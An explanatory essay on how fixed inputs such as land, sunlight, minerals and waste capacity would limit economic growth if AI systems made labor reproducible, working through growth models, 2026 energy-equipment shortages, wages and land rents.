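# Land, energy and raw materials as limits on growth when labor can be built from compute

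## Labor that can be built, and why growth would speed up

Economic growth is the rise over time in the total value of the goods and services an economy produces. Economists explain it by the inputs to production: workers, machines, buildings, land, energy, raw materials, and the knowledge of how to combine them. Some inputs, such as machines, are reproducible, meaning that an economy can make more of them by investing part of its output. Others, such as land area and the sunlight that reaches Earth, are fixed factors, whose total supply no investment can raise. Human labor fits neither category neatly. Populations do grow, but people in rich countries have long responded to rising incomes by having fewer children, so a bigger economy no longer leads to more workers.

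AI could turn labor into a reproducible input. A compute worker is an AI system, including the hardware that runs it, that does the work of one person, and an economy can build more of them as needed. With this change, standard growth models produce growth several times faster than today's, sometimes more than ten times faster. Growth is much slower in these models if something important stays fixed, and the obvious candidates are land, sunlight, minerals and the planet's capacity to shed heat.

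### Output from machines and workers

A production function is a rule that gives an economy's output for any amounts of its inputs. Take a small economy in which 100 machines and 100 workers produce 100 units of output a year, and suppose the rule is

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is the number of machines (economists say capital) and L is the number of workers. Double both inputs and output doubles, to 200. This property is constant returns to scale. The usual argument for it is replication: a second copy of every factory, with a second workforce to run it, ought to produce as much as the first.

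If only the machines double, output rises from 100 to 126. A third hundred machines brings it to 144 and a fourth to 159, so the successive additions add 26 units, then 18, then about 15. Returns diminish because, as Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the workers are eventually fully occupied with the machines they already have.

Each exponent in the formula is an input's output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1 percent. Here it is one-third for machines and two-thirds for workers. Under competition, each machine earns what one more machine would add to output, which at the start is a third of a unit. The hundred machines therefore earn 33 of the 100 units, and the workers earn the other 67. An input's fraction of total income is its factor share, and under competition this share equals the elasticity.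 This lets economists infer elasticities, which nobody can observe directly, from the incomes that statisticians record every year. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put capital's share at 33 percent, so the toy economy is close to a real one in this respect.

### Why machines alone cannot keep growth going

Suppose the toy economy saves a fifth of its output each year, one unit of output buys one machine, and 5 percent of machines wear out annually. In the first year it builds 20 machines and loses 5, so the number of machines grows quickly. But losses rise in proportion to the number of machines, while output rises more slowly. By the time the economy has 800 machines, output has only doubled, to 200. It then builds 40 machines a year and loses 40, so growth stops. A higher saving rate would let the economy grow larger, but growth would still eventually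 stop.

Real economies keep growing because technology makes each worker more effective. Trammell and Korinek put this improvement at about 2 percent a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. If each worker can do this year what 1.02 workers did last year, the workforce has in effect grown by 2 percent. The stock of machines can then grow by 2 percent with no fall in returns, and output also grows by 2 percent. Davidson gives the same figure for growth in output per person in the leading economies since 1900.

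For most of the last 10,000 years, on the account that Davidson favors, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. Labor was reproducible, though slowly, and the growth rate itself rose. It took thousands of years to go from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, then only a few hundred to reach 3 percent. Around 1880, families in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they got richer, so higher output no longer led to more people, and the growth rate leveled off. The early data are shaky, and some economists would credit institutions more than population. Still, this is the only precedent for an economy whose labor force expands with its output, and its growth accelerated.

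### Building the workers too

Machines can replace workers to varying degrees. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how strongly the mix of two inputs changes when their relative price changes. It is high if firms replace many workers with machines when wages rise, and low if they replace few. When σ is below one, the scarce input holds output back and takes a growing share of income, whereas above one the plentiful input can sustain growth by itself. The toy economy has constant shares, so its elasticity is exactly one. Trammell and Korinek read the evidence on capital and labor today as showing an elasticity no higher than one. For them, the central question about AI is whether and when it will raise the elasticity enough for capital to drive growth alone.

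Go straight to the extreme, where a compute worker can do whatever a person can. Suppose that it costs one unit of output, like a machine, and wears out just as fast. The economy now divides its savings between the two, and since labor's elasticity is twice that of machines, it does best with two compute workers for every machine. A stock of 100 machines and 200 compute workers produces 159 units, or 0.53 per item. A stock ten times as large produces 1,587 units, which is again 0.53 per item. (The original hundred people still add something, but less and less of the total.) The return no longer falls. Let K stand for the value of the whole stock, machines and compute workers together, and let A stand for the 0.53:

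Y = AK

Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With a fifth of output saved and 5 percent of the stock wearing out, the stock grows by 0.2 × 0.53 − 0.05, or about 5.6 percent a year. Output grows at the same rate, and nothing in the model slows it down. The only change is that the output elasticities of the reproducible inputs now add up to one, compared with one-third when the economy could build only machines. This growth occurs without any improvement in technology.

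A rate of 5.6 percent would be remarkable for a rich country, though China has sustained more. The growth rate depends heavily on the cost of a compute worker. If that cost falls to a tenth of a unit, A rises to about 2.5 and the growth rate to 44 percent. Davidson calls world growth "explosive" when it exceeds 30 percent a year, which is roughly ten times the present rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, did this calculation with American figures: a capital stock of $70 trillion, 165 million workers, a labor elasticity of 0.7 and no technological progress. Growth passes 30 percent a year if a compute worker costs less than $150,000 multiplied by the saving rate to the power 10/7. At a saving rate of 20 percent, that threshold is about $15,000. They estimated the actual cost from the price of AI chips and a rough estimate that the human brain performs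 10^15 operations a second. The result was also about $15,000, so the cost in their central case is about equal to the threshold. They concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at those chip prices if the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is within the range of serious estimates. They also left out the cost of robot bodies and the rise in chip prices that demand for compute workers would cause. However, they expected hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years, and software may come to need less computation than a brain does. Their finding that growth is sensitive to the cost of a compute worker is therefore more reliable than the 30 percent forecast.

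Compute workers could also do research, which would raise A too. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Good ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances, which works against this acceleration. Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth keeps accelerating as long as the elasticities of the reproducible inputs sum to more than about 0.68. Growth could therefore accelerate even if one input stayed fixed, provided output did not depend too heavily on it.

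Taken literally, several of these models predict infinite output within a finite time, which Davidson lists among the objections to them. No real economy will do this, so the models must break down at some point, but how far growth gets before then still matters. Most economists have not expected growth to accelerate like this. In the survey Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in output per person would average below 5 percent a year until 2100. However, the survey questions did not mention the possibility of advanced AI, so the answers are poor evidence of what those experts would expect if labor became reproducible.

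### Full automation is an assumption

The Y = AK result requires compute workers that can do every task, including physical work. Any tasks left to people become the bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu worked through a case in which a tenth of all tasks resist automation and the other nine-tenths become practically free. With an elasticity of substitution of one-half between tasks, output rises a hundredfold as people move into the remaining tenth, then stops rising. If the rise took only a decade or two, growth would be explosive during that time.

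Trammell and Korinek make a decent argument that full automation will come eventually. They point out that if machines that can do all work are possible at some price, rising wages will eventually exceed that price, even if the machines never improve, though this doesn't establish when. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a quicker route, in which accumulating data keeps widening the range of tasks that capital can perform. On this account, data and capital reinforce each other and produce runaway growth, although either one alone would produce only finite growth.

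AI systems at the end of 2026 are some way short of full automation but improving fast. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted as the time a skilled person would need. In METR's original results, on mostly software tasks, that length doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that its test tasks are self-contained and that a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no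 program can grade. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported.

Tests on real paid work give lower numbers. The Remote Labor Index has 240 freelance projects that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. By July 2026, the best model delivered work that a client would accept on 16.1 percent of them, up from 2.5 percent the previous October, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. When the research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's tasks, the two best met 65 percent of the standards set for a human employee, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They count that as a fail because all of the work would have gone back for revision. They had also dropped one chart-making task because a model could now usually do it in one try. At OpenAI,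 agents finished 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. People still set the research priorities and judged the results, according to the company's own *Research acceleration* (2026).

Economists who model the next few years mostly assume partial automation. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) consider three paths for cognitive work up to 2030. In the most modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

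Hardware is also a constraint. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million compute workers, a sixteenth of the American workforce, if the software were as capable and efficient as a brain. But the stock of chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, in a little over three years it could run as many compute workers as there are people in the American workforce.

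### What is still fixed

The main objection to those doublings is that natural resources could limit them. Building a compute worker requires mining and refining materials for the chips, finding land for the data center, generating electricity and getting rid of the heat, all of which the model leaves out. Trammell and Korinek call this a common objection to growth driven by automation, and they accept its logic. If a third input is fixed and the others substitute for it poorly, it eventually holds output back however good the AI is, and its owners end up with nearly all the income. Even if land has an output elasticity of only 0.05, the elasticities of everything the economy can build sum to 0.95 instead of one, which is enough to bring back diminishing returns.

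People who take fast growth seriously disagree about how much weight to give resource limits. Trammell and Korinek think a hard resource limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, though they expect resources to slow growth somewhat. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they cite bottlenecks in land, energy and capital among their reasons for not going higher. An economy can add power plants and factories over time, but it can't make more land.

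## Inputs that cannot be made and inputs that are only slow to make

A company that wants to open a data center needs land and, often, a gas turbine to generate electricity. Both can run short, but investment can end only the turbine shortage. If the price of turbines doubled and stayed there for ten years, manufacturers would build more factories and produce more turbines. If the price of land doubled, owners would drain marshes and put up taller buildings, but the planet would have the same amount of land, apart from some reclaimed coastline. Land is therefore a fixed factor, meaning that its total supply does not respond to price, even in the long run.

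The total supply of a fixed factor cannot grow, but the amount in use can rise for a long time. A solar farm in a desert, for example, captures sunlight that used to warm sand. A fixed factor therefore begins to hold growth back only when the unused part runs low or is worse than what the economy used first. The limit also depends on where the economy can operate, since data centers in orbit could run on sunlight that misses Earth.

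### Four kinds of fixed factor

Eden and Kuruc (2023), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, ask whether more people make each person richer or poorer. They sort natural resources into three classes: fossil fuels, which are gone once used; timber and fish, which can run out but grow back; and land, minerals and sunlight, which are finite but do not run out with use. In the long run, fossil fuels contribute nothing, and the other resources settle at levels that do not depend on population size.

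Their classes suit questions about the distant future. Four classes work better for asking how fast an economy can grow and for how long, because land and sunlight limit growth in different ways and waste needs a separate class.

Land and metal in use are lasting stocks, which limit how many things can exist at once. Eden and Kuruc give the example of lithium. Products can hold only so much of it at any one time, but using it does not reduce the amount, and recyclers can later move it to a more valuable product. Similarly, if every robot contains a few kilograms of copper, the available copper limits the number of robots, but a worn-out robot can supply most of the copper for its replacement. Metal still in the ground is harder to count, because miners reach poorer ore as they go.

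Sunlight is a capped flow, meaning that it arrives at a nearly constant rate and nobody can use next year's supply early. The cap limits how much machinery the economy can run at one time, however much it has accumulated. Fish and timber are also capped flows if people manage them well, since the yearly harvest then depends on how fast the fish breed and the trees grow. But overharvesting can destroy these stocks, whereas collecting sunlight doesn't reduce the future supply.

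Oil is a stock that the economy uses up, so the limit is on the total amount ever burned. Faster growth in use exhausts it sooner, which means oil can power only the start of a boom. A fuel that would last 100 years at today's rate of use would last about 47 years if use grew by 3 percent a year, and about 13 years if use grew by 30 percent a year.

The last kind is a limited capacity to absorb waste. Eden and Kuruc treat the atmosphere's room for greenhouse gases as an exhaustible resource, much like oil. This room has no physical end point, but governments have set limits because of the risks of climate change, and natural processes remove carbon dioxide too slowly to help much. Waste heat is closer to a capped flow, because the Earth constantly radiates heat into space but can radiate more only by becoming warmer.

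Waste also causes a problem for economists who infer output elasticities from shares of income. Nobody owns the atmosphere, and in most places nobody pays to put waste into it, so its recorded share of income can be close to zero even if the economy depends on it heavily.

### The shortages of 2026

A slow-to-build input is one that investment can expand, but only after a delay. Nearly everything data-center developers complained about in 2026 was a slow-to-build input.

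The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the standard figures on data centers' electricity use. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) gives a total of 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) for 2025, where one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. That was 17 percent more than the year before, and use by AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent. Data centers took about 1.7 percent of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a total from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 percent of the world total. In November it was still warning that their use could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

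Those projections show much slower growth than the hardware does. If the stock of Nvidia chips keeps doubling every ten months, its computing power will grow 64-fold in five years. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centers only to triple over the same period. Both can happen only if a unit of computing comes to need about a twentieth of the electricity it does now. If efficiency improves less than that, either the stock of chips will grow more slowly or electricity supply will have to grow faster than the IEA expects.

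The IEA's central projection has hardly changed in a year, despite a surge in investment. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) attributes this to bottlenecks in the supply of energy equipment and technology. It lists gas turbines, transformers (which change the voltage of electricity), grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one module. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's work, gives lead times of five years for gas turbines, two to three for transformers and one to two for high-end memory.

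Gas turbines are the clearest example of such a shortage. Worldwide orders jumped 70 percent in 2025. By July 2026, GE Vernova, one of the three big manufacturers, had contracts or reservations for 116 gigawatts (GW) of turbines and was just reaching production of 20 GW a year (GE Vernova, 2026). At that rate, the backlog would take almost six years to clear. But the company plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If production rises steadily in between, the backlog would clear around the end of 2030. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company was offering new customers delivery in 2031, which fits this estimate.

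The other suppliers also have large backlogs. Siemens Energy had nearly 70 GW of gas turbines on backlog and lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*), and it plans to raise its capacity to make transformers by 50 percent by 2030. Mitsubishi has 35 GW of large turbines on order and intends to double its manufacturing capacity (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). The shortage has also brought Ansaldo back into the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*), whereas high land prices have never expanded the supply of land in this way.

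Still, manufacturers have been careful. *The IEA Weighs in* projects that they will enlarge existing factories modestly and build few new ones. Their caution is understandable, because a new factory takes many years to pay for itself and the data-center boom might end first. But Siemens Energy's executives think high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). If other manufacturers come to agree, they will have more reason to build.

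Grid connections depend partly on permission. Queues are already long in many regions, and the IEA notes that several jurisdictions have stopped accepting new data centers while grid operators work through existing requests. These pauses only cause delay, but a permanent ban would act as a fixed factor in the place that imposed it, even though the limit would be legal rather than physical. Some American developers are trying to avoid the queue by generating power from gas on site. The IEA calculates that for reliable supply they need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than their demand, and the turbines come from the same overbooked factories.

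The most pressing chip shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The IEA expects this shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Advanced chip factories may be the hardest of these inputs to multiply, because they depend on long chains of specialized suppliers, and a single company makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. But chip factories are a small part of everything an economy builds, so it could start many of them at once and accept the delay.

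### Why a delay does not cap growth

The economy from the previous section that built cheap compute workers grew by 44 percent a year, but it put everything it built to work immediately. Now suppose that everything takes d years to arrive. The machines and compute workers that start work this year are then the ones the economy paid for d years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of (1 + g)^d. Its growth rate g has to satisfy

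g = sA / (1 + g)^d − δ

where s is the saving rate (still a fifth), δ is the yearly wear (still 5 percent) and A is output per unit of stock. If d is zero, the formula gives the old 44 percent. If d is five years, as for a gas turbine in 2026, growth falls to about 17 percent. The more expensive compute workers gave growth of 5.6 percent, and the same delay reduces that to 3.8 percent.

So delay sets an economy back, especially one that would otherwise grow fast, but it does not stop growth. Each year's larger output funds a larger batch of construction, and when the batch arrives it is as productive as the one before it. A fixed factor does lasting damage because it makes each new batch less productive than the last, and ordering ahead cannot prevent that.

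Delays in making an input can still limit growth over a decade. GE Vernova's plans would increase turbine production by about 11 percent a year, far below the 30 percent that counts as explosive growth. If production of all power equipment grew at that pace, an economy of compute workers would soon run short of electricity. But the plans are poor evidence of how fast production could grow, because the company based them on the demand it expects and the workers it can hire, and compute workers could build factories too. The IEA likewise considers very rapid growth in data-center demand less likely before 2030 because of the bottlenecks, but sees a chance of even higher demand after 2030 because companies are investing to remove them.

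### How much electricity one compute worker needs

Whether energy becomes a serious limit depends partly on how much of it a compute worker needs. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has a rated speed of about 3 × 10^16 operations a second. If the brain performs 10^15, the rough figure that Erdil and Besiroglu used, the server can do the thinking of 30 people. It also runs all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so it replaces roughly 130 employees. The server draws about 12 kilowatts. That is some 90 watts per employee, about as much as a human body gives off as heat, or 800 kilowatt-hours a year.

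Physical work also requires a body. A robot that draws one kilowatt and works nearly around the clock replaces about four people, which adds 250 watts per person replaced and brings the total to 340 watts. For comparison, world electricity use in 2025 averaged about 400 watts per person.

The robot's share of this is a reasonable guess. The figure for thinking is much less certain, because estimates of the brain's computation range from about 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. The last two columns show how many compute workers could run on all the electricity the world used in 2025.

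| Brain's operations per second | Power, thinking only | Power, with a robot body | Number, thinking only | Number, with robot bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.9 watts | 250 watts | 3.6 trillion | 13 billion |
| 10^15 | 90 watts | 340 watts | 36 billion | 9.6 billion |
| 10^17 | 9,000 watts | 9,250 watts | 360 million | 350 million |

At the lowest estimate, office work takes negligible electricity, and the robot's motors account for nearly all the power a physical worker needs. At the highest, the world's electricity supply could run only about twice as many compute workers as there are people in the American workforce, so power would be the bottleneck almost from the start. At the central estimate, the electricity that data centers used in 2025 could run about 600 million compute workers who only think. There are not enough chips to run that many, and much of that electricity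 goes to ordinary servers. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips could run only about a sixtieth as many in early 2026.

The true figure could be higher than 90 watts, because chips seldom reach their rated speed and AI software may use computation less efficiently than a brain does. It could also be lower, because newer chips do more computation per watt, and the IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But the IEA also finds that more demanding uses, including AI agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. A compute worker would be closer to an agent than to a chatbot, so the fall in energy per task doesn't show that the true figure is below 90 watts.

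These figures exclude the energy needed to build the server and the robot, and the energy used by the work itself. In heavy industry, the work takes far more energy than running the worker. Smelting one tonne of aluminum uses about 15,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a compute worker with a robot body for five years.

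## A growth model with one fixed input

In the simplest models, an economy of compute workers never slows down, because it can build everything it needs. Trammell and Korinek added one input that it cannot build, such as land, and worked out how growth changes. They assumed that other inputs can partly replace the fixed one. More machines and compute workers can always get more output from the same land, but each addition raises output by less than the one before.

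### Putting land into the formula

Their production function is

Y = A × F(K, L)^α × W^(1−α)

W is the amount of the fixed factor, which Trammell and Korinek call land for brevity, though it could equally be sunlight or minerals. F(K, L) combines capital with labor at constant returns to scale. Under full automation, F grows in proportion to the stock of machines and compute workers. A here is the general level of technology.

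The exponent α is the output elasticity of the stock that the economy builds, and 1 − α is the elasticity of land. Under competition, landowners receive a fraction 1 − α of all income, however large the economy grows. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two shares, but the formula gives them as stated here.) Trammell and Korinek set land's share at 5 percent, slightly above what they believe natural resources earn today, so α is 0.95. Doubling the stock then raises output by 93 percent. Doubling output would require doubling the land as well.

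This economy has the same structure as the old one of machines and workers, except that the stock of machines and compute workers takes the place of machines, and land replaces workers as the input that doesn't grow. It also resembles the economy before industrialization, when land was the critical bottleneck, as NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* points out.

### Growth when technology keeps improving

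Suppose that technology improves by a steady gA percent a year. Output then grows by gA, plus α times the growth rate of the stock. Land adds nothing because it does not grow. If the economy saves a constant fraction of its output, the stock eventually grows at the same rate as output. (If output grew faster, saving would rise relative to the stock, and the stock would catch up.) Call the common rate g:

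g = gA + αg, and therefore g = gA / (1 − α)

The division by 1 − α comes from repeated rounds of saving. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent at once. The economy saves its usual fraction of the extra output, so in time the stock also grows by 1 percent, which raises output by another 0.95 percent. Further rounds of saving add 0.90 percent, then 0.86 percent, and so on, for a total of 20 percent. If machines are the only thing the economy can build, α is about 0.33, so each round adds about a third as much as the one before, and the total is only 1.5 percent.

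So with technology improving by 1 percent a year, automation raises long-run growth from 1.5 percent a year to 20 percent, even though land is fixed. Long-run growth falls to 10 percent a year if land's share is 10 percent, and to 5 percent if it is 20 percent. Some countries have reached 5 percent growth with human workers.

The formula also doesn't show how long the economy takes to reach its long-run rate, which can be a very long time. The economy that pays as much for a compute worker as for a machine grew by 5.6 percent a year without land or new technology. With a land share of 5 percent and technology that improves by 1 percent a year, its output grows by about 6 percent a year at first, 10 percent after half a century, and less than 14 percent after a century. If compute workers cost a tenth as much, growth starts at 43 percent and falls slowly toward the long-run rate of 20 percent.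 For the first few decades, the cost of a compute worker therefore matters much more than the long-run formula.

That cost can itself keep falling, which gives growth another source. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) presents an early model of this kind, and Trammell and Korinek follow its treatment of fixed inputs. The elasticities of Hanson's inputs sum to only 0.77, which is equivalent to a fixed factor with a share of 23 percent. In the model, general technology improves by 1 percent a year and the price of computers halves every two years. The economy grows by 4.3 percent a year before machines can replace people and by 45 percent afterward. Nearly all of the increase depends on the falling price, since the same formula would give a little over 4 percent if computers stopped getting cheaper. A large fixed factor is therefore compatible with explosive growth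 as long as compute workers keep getting much cheaper, but the price of computers cannot halve every two years forever.

### The plateau when technology stands still

Without new technology, growth must eventually stop, because the average product (output divided by the stock) falls as the stock grows. At a land share of 5 percent, each doubling of the stock multiplies output by 1.93, so the average product falls by 3.4 percent. Halving it takes 20 doublings, or about a million-fold increase in the stock. At a land share of 20 percent, each doubling lowers the average product by 12.9 percent, and halving it takes five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

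The number of doublings needed to halve the average product is always one divided by the fixed factor's share. When human workers are the fixed factor, their share is two-thirds, so one and a half doublings are enough. This is why an economy that can build only machines slows down so soon.

Growth ends when all savings go to replacing what wears out. With a fifth of output saved and 5 percent of the stock wearing out, that happens when the average product reaches 0.25. The economy with the more expensive compute workers starts at 0.53, so its average product has to fall by slightly more than half. The table shows how long this economy takes to slow down and how large it is when growth stops.

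| Land's share | Fall in average product per doubling | Doublings that halve it | Years until growth falls to half its initial rate | Output at the plateau, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3.4 percent | 20 | about 160 | 1.5 million times |
| 10 percent | 6.7 percent | 10 | about 80 | 850 times |
| 20 percent | 12.9 percent | 5 | about 40 | 20 times |

Output plateaus in every row, because any land share above zero is enough to create a plateau. The level of the plateau rises steeply as the share falls. Cutting the share from 20 percent to 5 percent raises it from 20 times the initial output to more than a million times. We can therefore infer very little about the next fifty years from a proof that growth must end.

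The top row also can't be taken literally. At a land share of 5 percent, the average product halves only once there is a million times as much machinery, and the planet does not have room for that. An absolute limit on energy or space would end growth long before then. In the bottom row, diminishing returns could account for most of the slowdown in growth.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it concentrated on reproducing itself. With no other improvement in technology, it could double in about a year, or in about two years with moderate saving. At that pace, 20 doublings would take 20 to 40 years, or roughly 28 to 57 years after allowing for the fall in the average product along the way. At a land share of 20 percent, the same economy would lose half its average product in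 7 to 13 years, so a boom could last for a decade or for several, depending on the land share.

### What people would earn

If a compute worker can replace a person completely, that person's wage equals what one more compute worker would add to output. If production needs no land, this wage stays level as the stock of compute workers grows. With a land share of 5 percent, it falls by 3.4 percent each time the stock doubles, and by about a fifth by the time output has risen a hundredfold.

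Compute workers lower the wage more than land does. In the original economy, with 100 machines and 100 people, the yearly wage was 0.67 units of output. Once the economy has built the best mix of machines and compute workers, the wage falls to 0.53 if a compute worker costs as much as a machine and to 0.25 if it costs a tenth as much, with no effect from land in either case.

In Trammell and Korinek's model, better technology does not permanently raise these wages, even if it makes people and machines equally more productive. Savers respond to higher returns by building more, until the return falls back to the lowest level they will accept. People and compute workers are interchangeable, so the wage moves with that return. Output could grow by 20 percent a year indefinitely while the wage stayed flat.

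Wages can rise if people and machines are imperfect substitutes. Trammell and Korinek examine the case in which technology improves only the machines, and they find that wages rise only if α > ρ. The symbol ρ is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution between people and machines: ρ = 1 − 1/σ, so it equals one when the two are perfect substitutes. Rearranged, the condition is

σ < 1 / (1 − α)

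Wages therefore rise if σ is below 20 when land's share is 5 percent, or below 5 when it is 20 percent. Extra machines make whatever is distinctive about human work scarcer and more valuable, and below these thresholds this effect outweighs the effect of having less land for each worker and machine. An elasticity of 20 is close to perfect substitution, while present estimates for capital and labor are around one or lower. If land's share is small, people would have to become almost completely replaceable before the limited supply of land made wages fall.

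Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic result by modeling automation task by task. In their model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks always remain for people. Without a fixed factor, wages can rise forever, because capital accumulates faster than automation spreads and labor stays scarce in the remaining tasks. A fixed factor limits how much capital is worth accumulating. Automation then outpaces capital accumulation, labor stops being scarce, and the wage settles at the return on capital, even though some tasks are never automated.

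In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the fixed factor has a share of 10 percent. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labor loses its scarcity value after 25, while the capital stock is still growing toward its limit. So wages can start falling well before output levels off. But the simulation has no technological progress other than automation. In another version of the model in the same paper, machines also do research, and wages rise along with everything else. Korinek and Suh did not combine research and a fixed factor in one model, so they leave open which effect would be stronger.

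In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) warns that wages could fall below what a person needs to live on. Hanson had raised the same possibility for an economy where machines cost less to keep than people do. Such low wages would not necessarily make people poor, since they might also have income from property.

### Who collects the rent

Landowners do well in all of these models. If land's share of output stays at 5 percent, a hundredfold rise in output raises rents a hundredfold, although the landowners have added nothing. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) go further in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, concluding that the owners of inputs the economy cannot reproduce eventually capture all the gains.

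Owners of machines and compute workers receive 95 percent of income. In the long run, competition leaves them with only enough to replace what wears out and to reward savers for waiting. The 5 percent that goes to landowners as rent is pure surplus, because the land would be there whether or not anyone paid for it.

For the same reason, a government can tax rent without shrinking the economy. A heavy tax on machines would lead people to build fewer of them, but no tax reduces the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a tax on rent could compensate workers, so that automation leaves everyone better off. The tax could raise enough money to do this. Workers earned about two-thirds of output before automation, and once output has risen about thirteenfold, 5 percent of it equals that entire wage bill. In practice, a tax office would have to separate the value of land from the value of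 the buildings on it, and landowners would resist.

Without redistribution, workers could lose out even if factories needed no land, because people need somewhere to live and rising rents reduce what a given wage can buy. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a city in which rich landowners occupy the center and everyone else moves farther out and commutes longer.

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats ownership of the fixed factor as the main question. The model uses almost the same formula but allows AI systems to own property. If people own all the land, they receive all the rent on top of their wages, and the machines receive only their upkeep. If machines own the land, the rent pays for more machines. In that case, human earnings shrink toward zero as machines improve, unless the machines have no use for the resources that people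 live on or need something that only people can make.

Rents need not rise at every stage. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models people who divide a fixed amount of resources between automated goods, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. Suppose automated goods halve in price. If people buy less than twice as many, they have money left over and spend some of it on land, which raises its rent. If they buy more than twice as many, they spend less on land and its rent falls. The model holds total resources constant, so it describes only how spending shifts between goods. In a growing economy, rents can also rise because people have more to spend.

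Song also finds that dividing land equally reduces inequality if landowners are rich in other ways, but can increase it if land was the main asset of people who had little else.

### Does the result depend on an exponent of exactly one?

The economist Samuel Hammond thinks the case for explosive growth depends on a mathematical accident. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, he points out that the basic model is highly sensitive to the exponent on the reproducible inputs. Diminishing returns eventually set in if the exponent is slightly below one, while output accelerates toward infinity if it is slightly above. Hammond calls explosive growth "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics." He expects AI to speed growth up, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and he struggles to imagine growth of 30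 percent a year being sustained.

Hammond is right about the distant future, but over a decade an exponent of 0.95 behaves much like an exponent of one, with no abrupt change in growth at exactly one. Without new technology, the economy with cheap compute workers would grow by 44 percent a year if land did not matter, and its output would rise 39-fold in ten years. With a land share of 5 percent, output would rise 25-fold over the same period, and growth would stay above 30 percent a year for about 18 years.

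At a land share of 20 percent, the objection is much stronger. Output rises less than tenfold in ten years, and growth exceeds 30 percent only in the first two. If compute workers cost as much as machines, growth never comes near 30 percent, with or without land. Explosive growth therefore requires cheap compute workers and a small land share, though a range of values works for each.

The economist Brian Albrecht applies similar reasoning to incomes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. He argues that the owners of capital can end up with practically all income only if the return on capital stays above what savers require however much capital accumulates, and that a need for land would prevent this. This is also correct in the limit. But at a land share of 5 percent, the capital stock could grow about three-million-fold before the return fell to what savers require, and by then human wages would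 be a negligible part of income.

Erdil and Besiroglu's second answer to the knife edge is that research can outweigh diminishing returns. They use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that technology improves by about 25 percent each time research effort doubles. If compute workers do the research, effort can double whenever the stock does. Because land is fixed, each doubling of the stock lowers the average product by 3.4 percent, or by 12.9 percent at the higher land share. The gain from research is larger in both cases, so growth accelerates. The two effects cancel only when the fixed factor's share reaches about 32 percent, which is the source of their threshold of 0.68. Trammell and Korinek derive the same condition.

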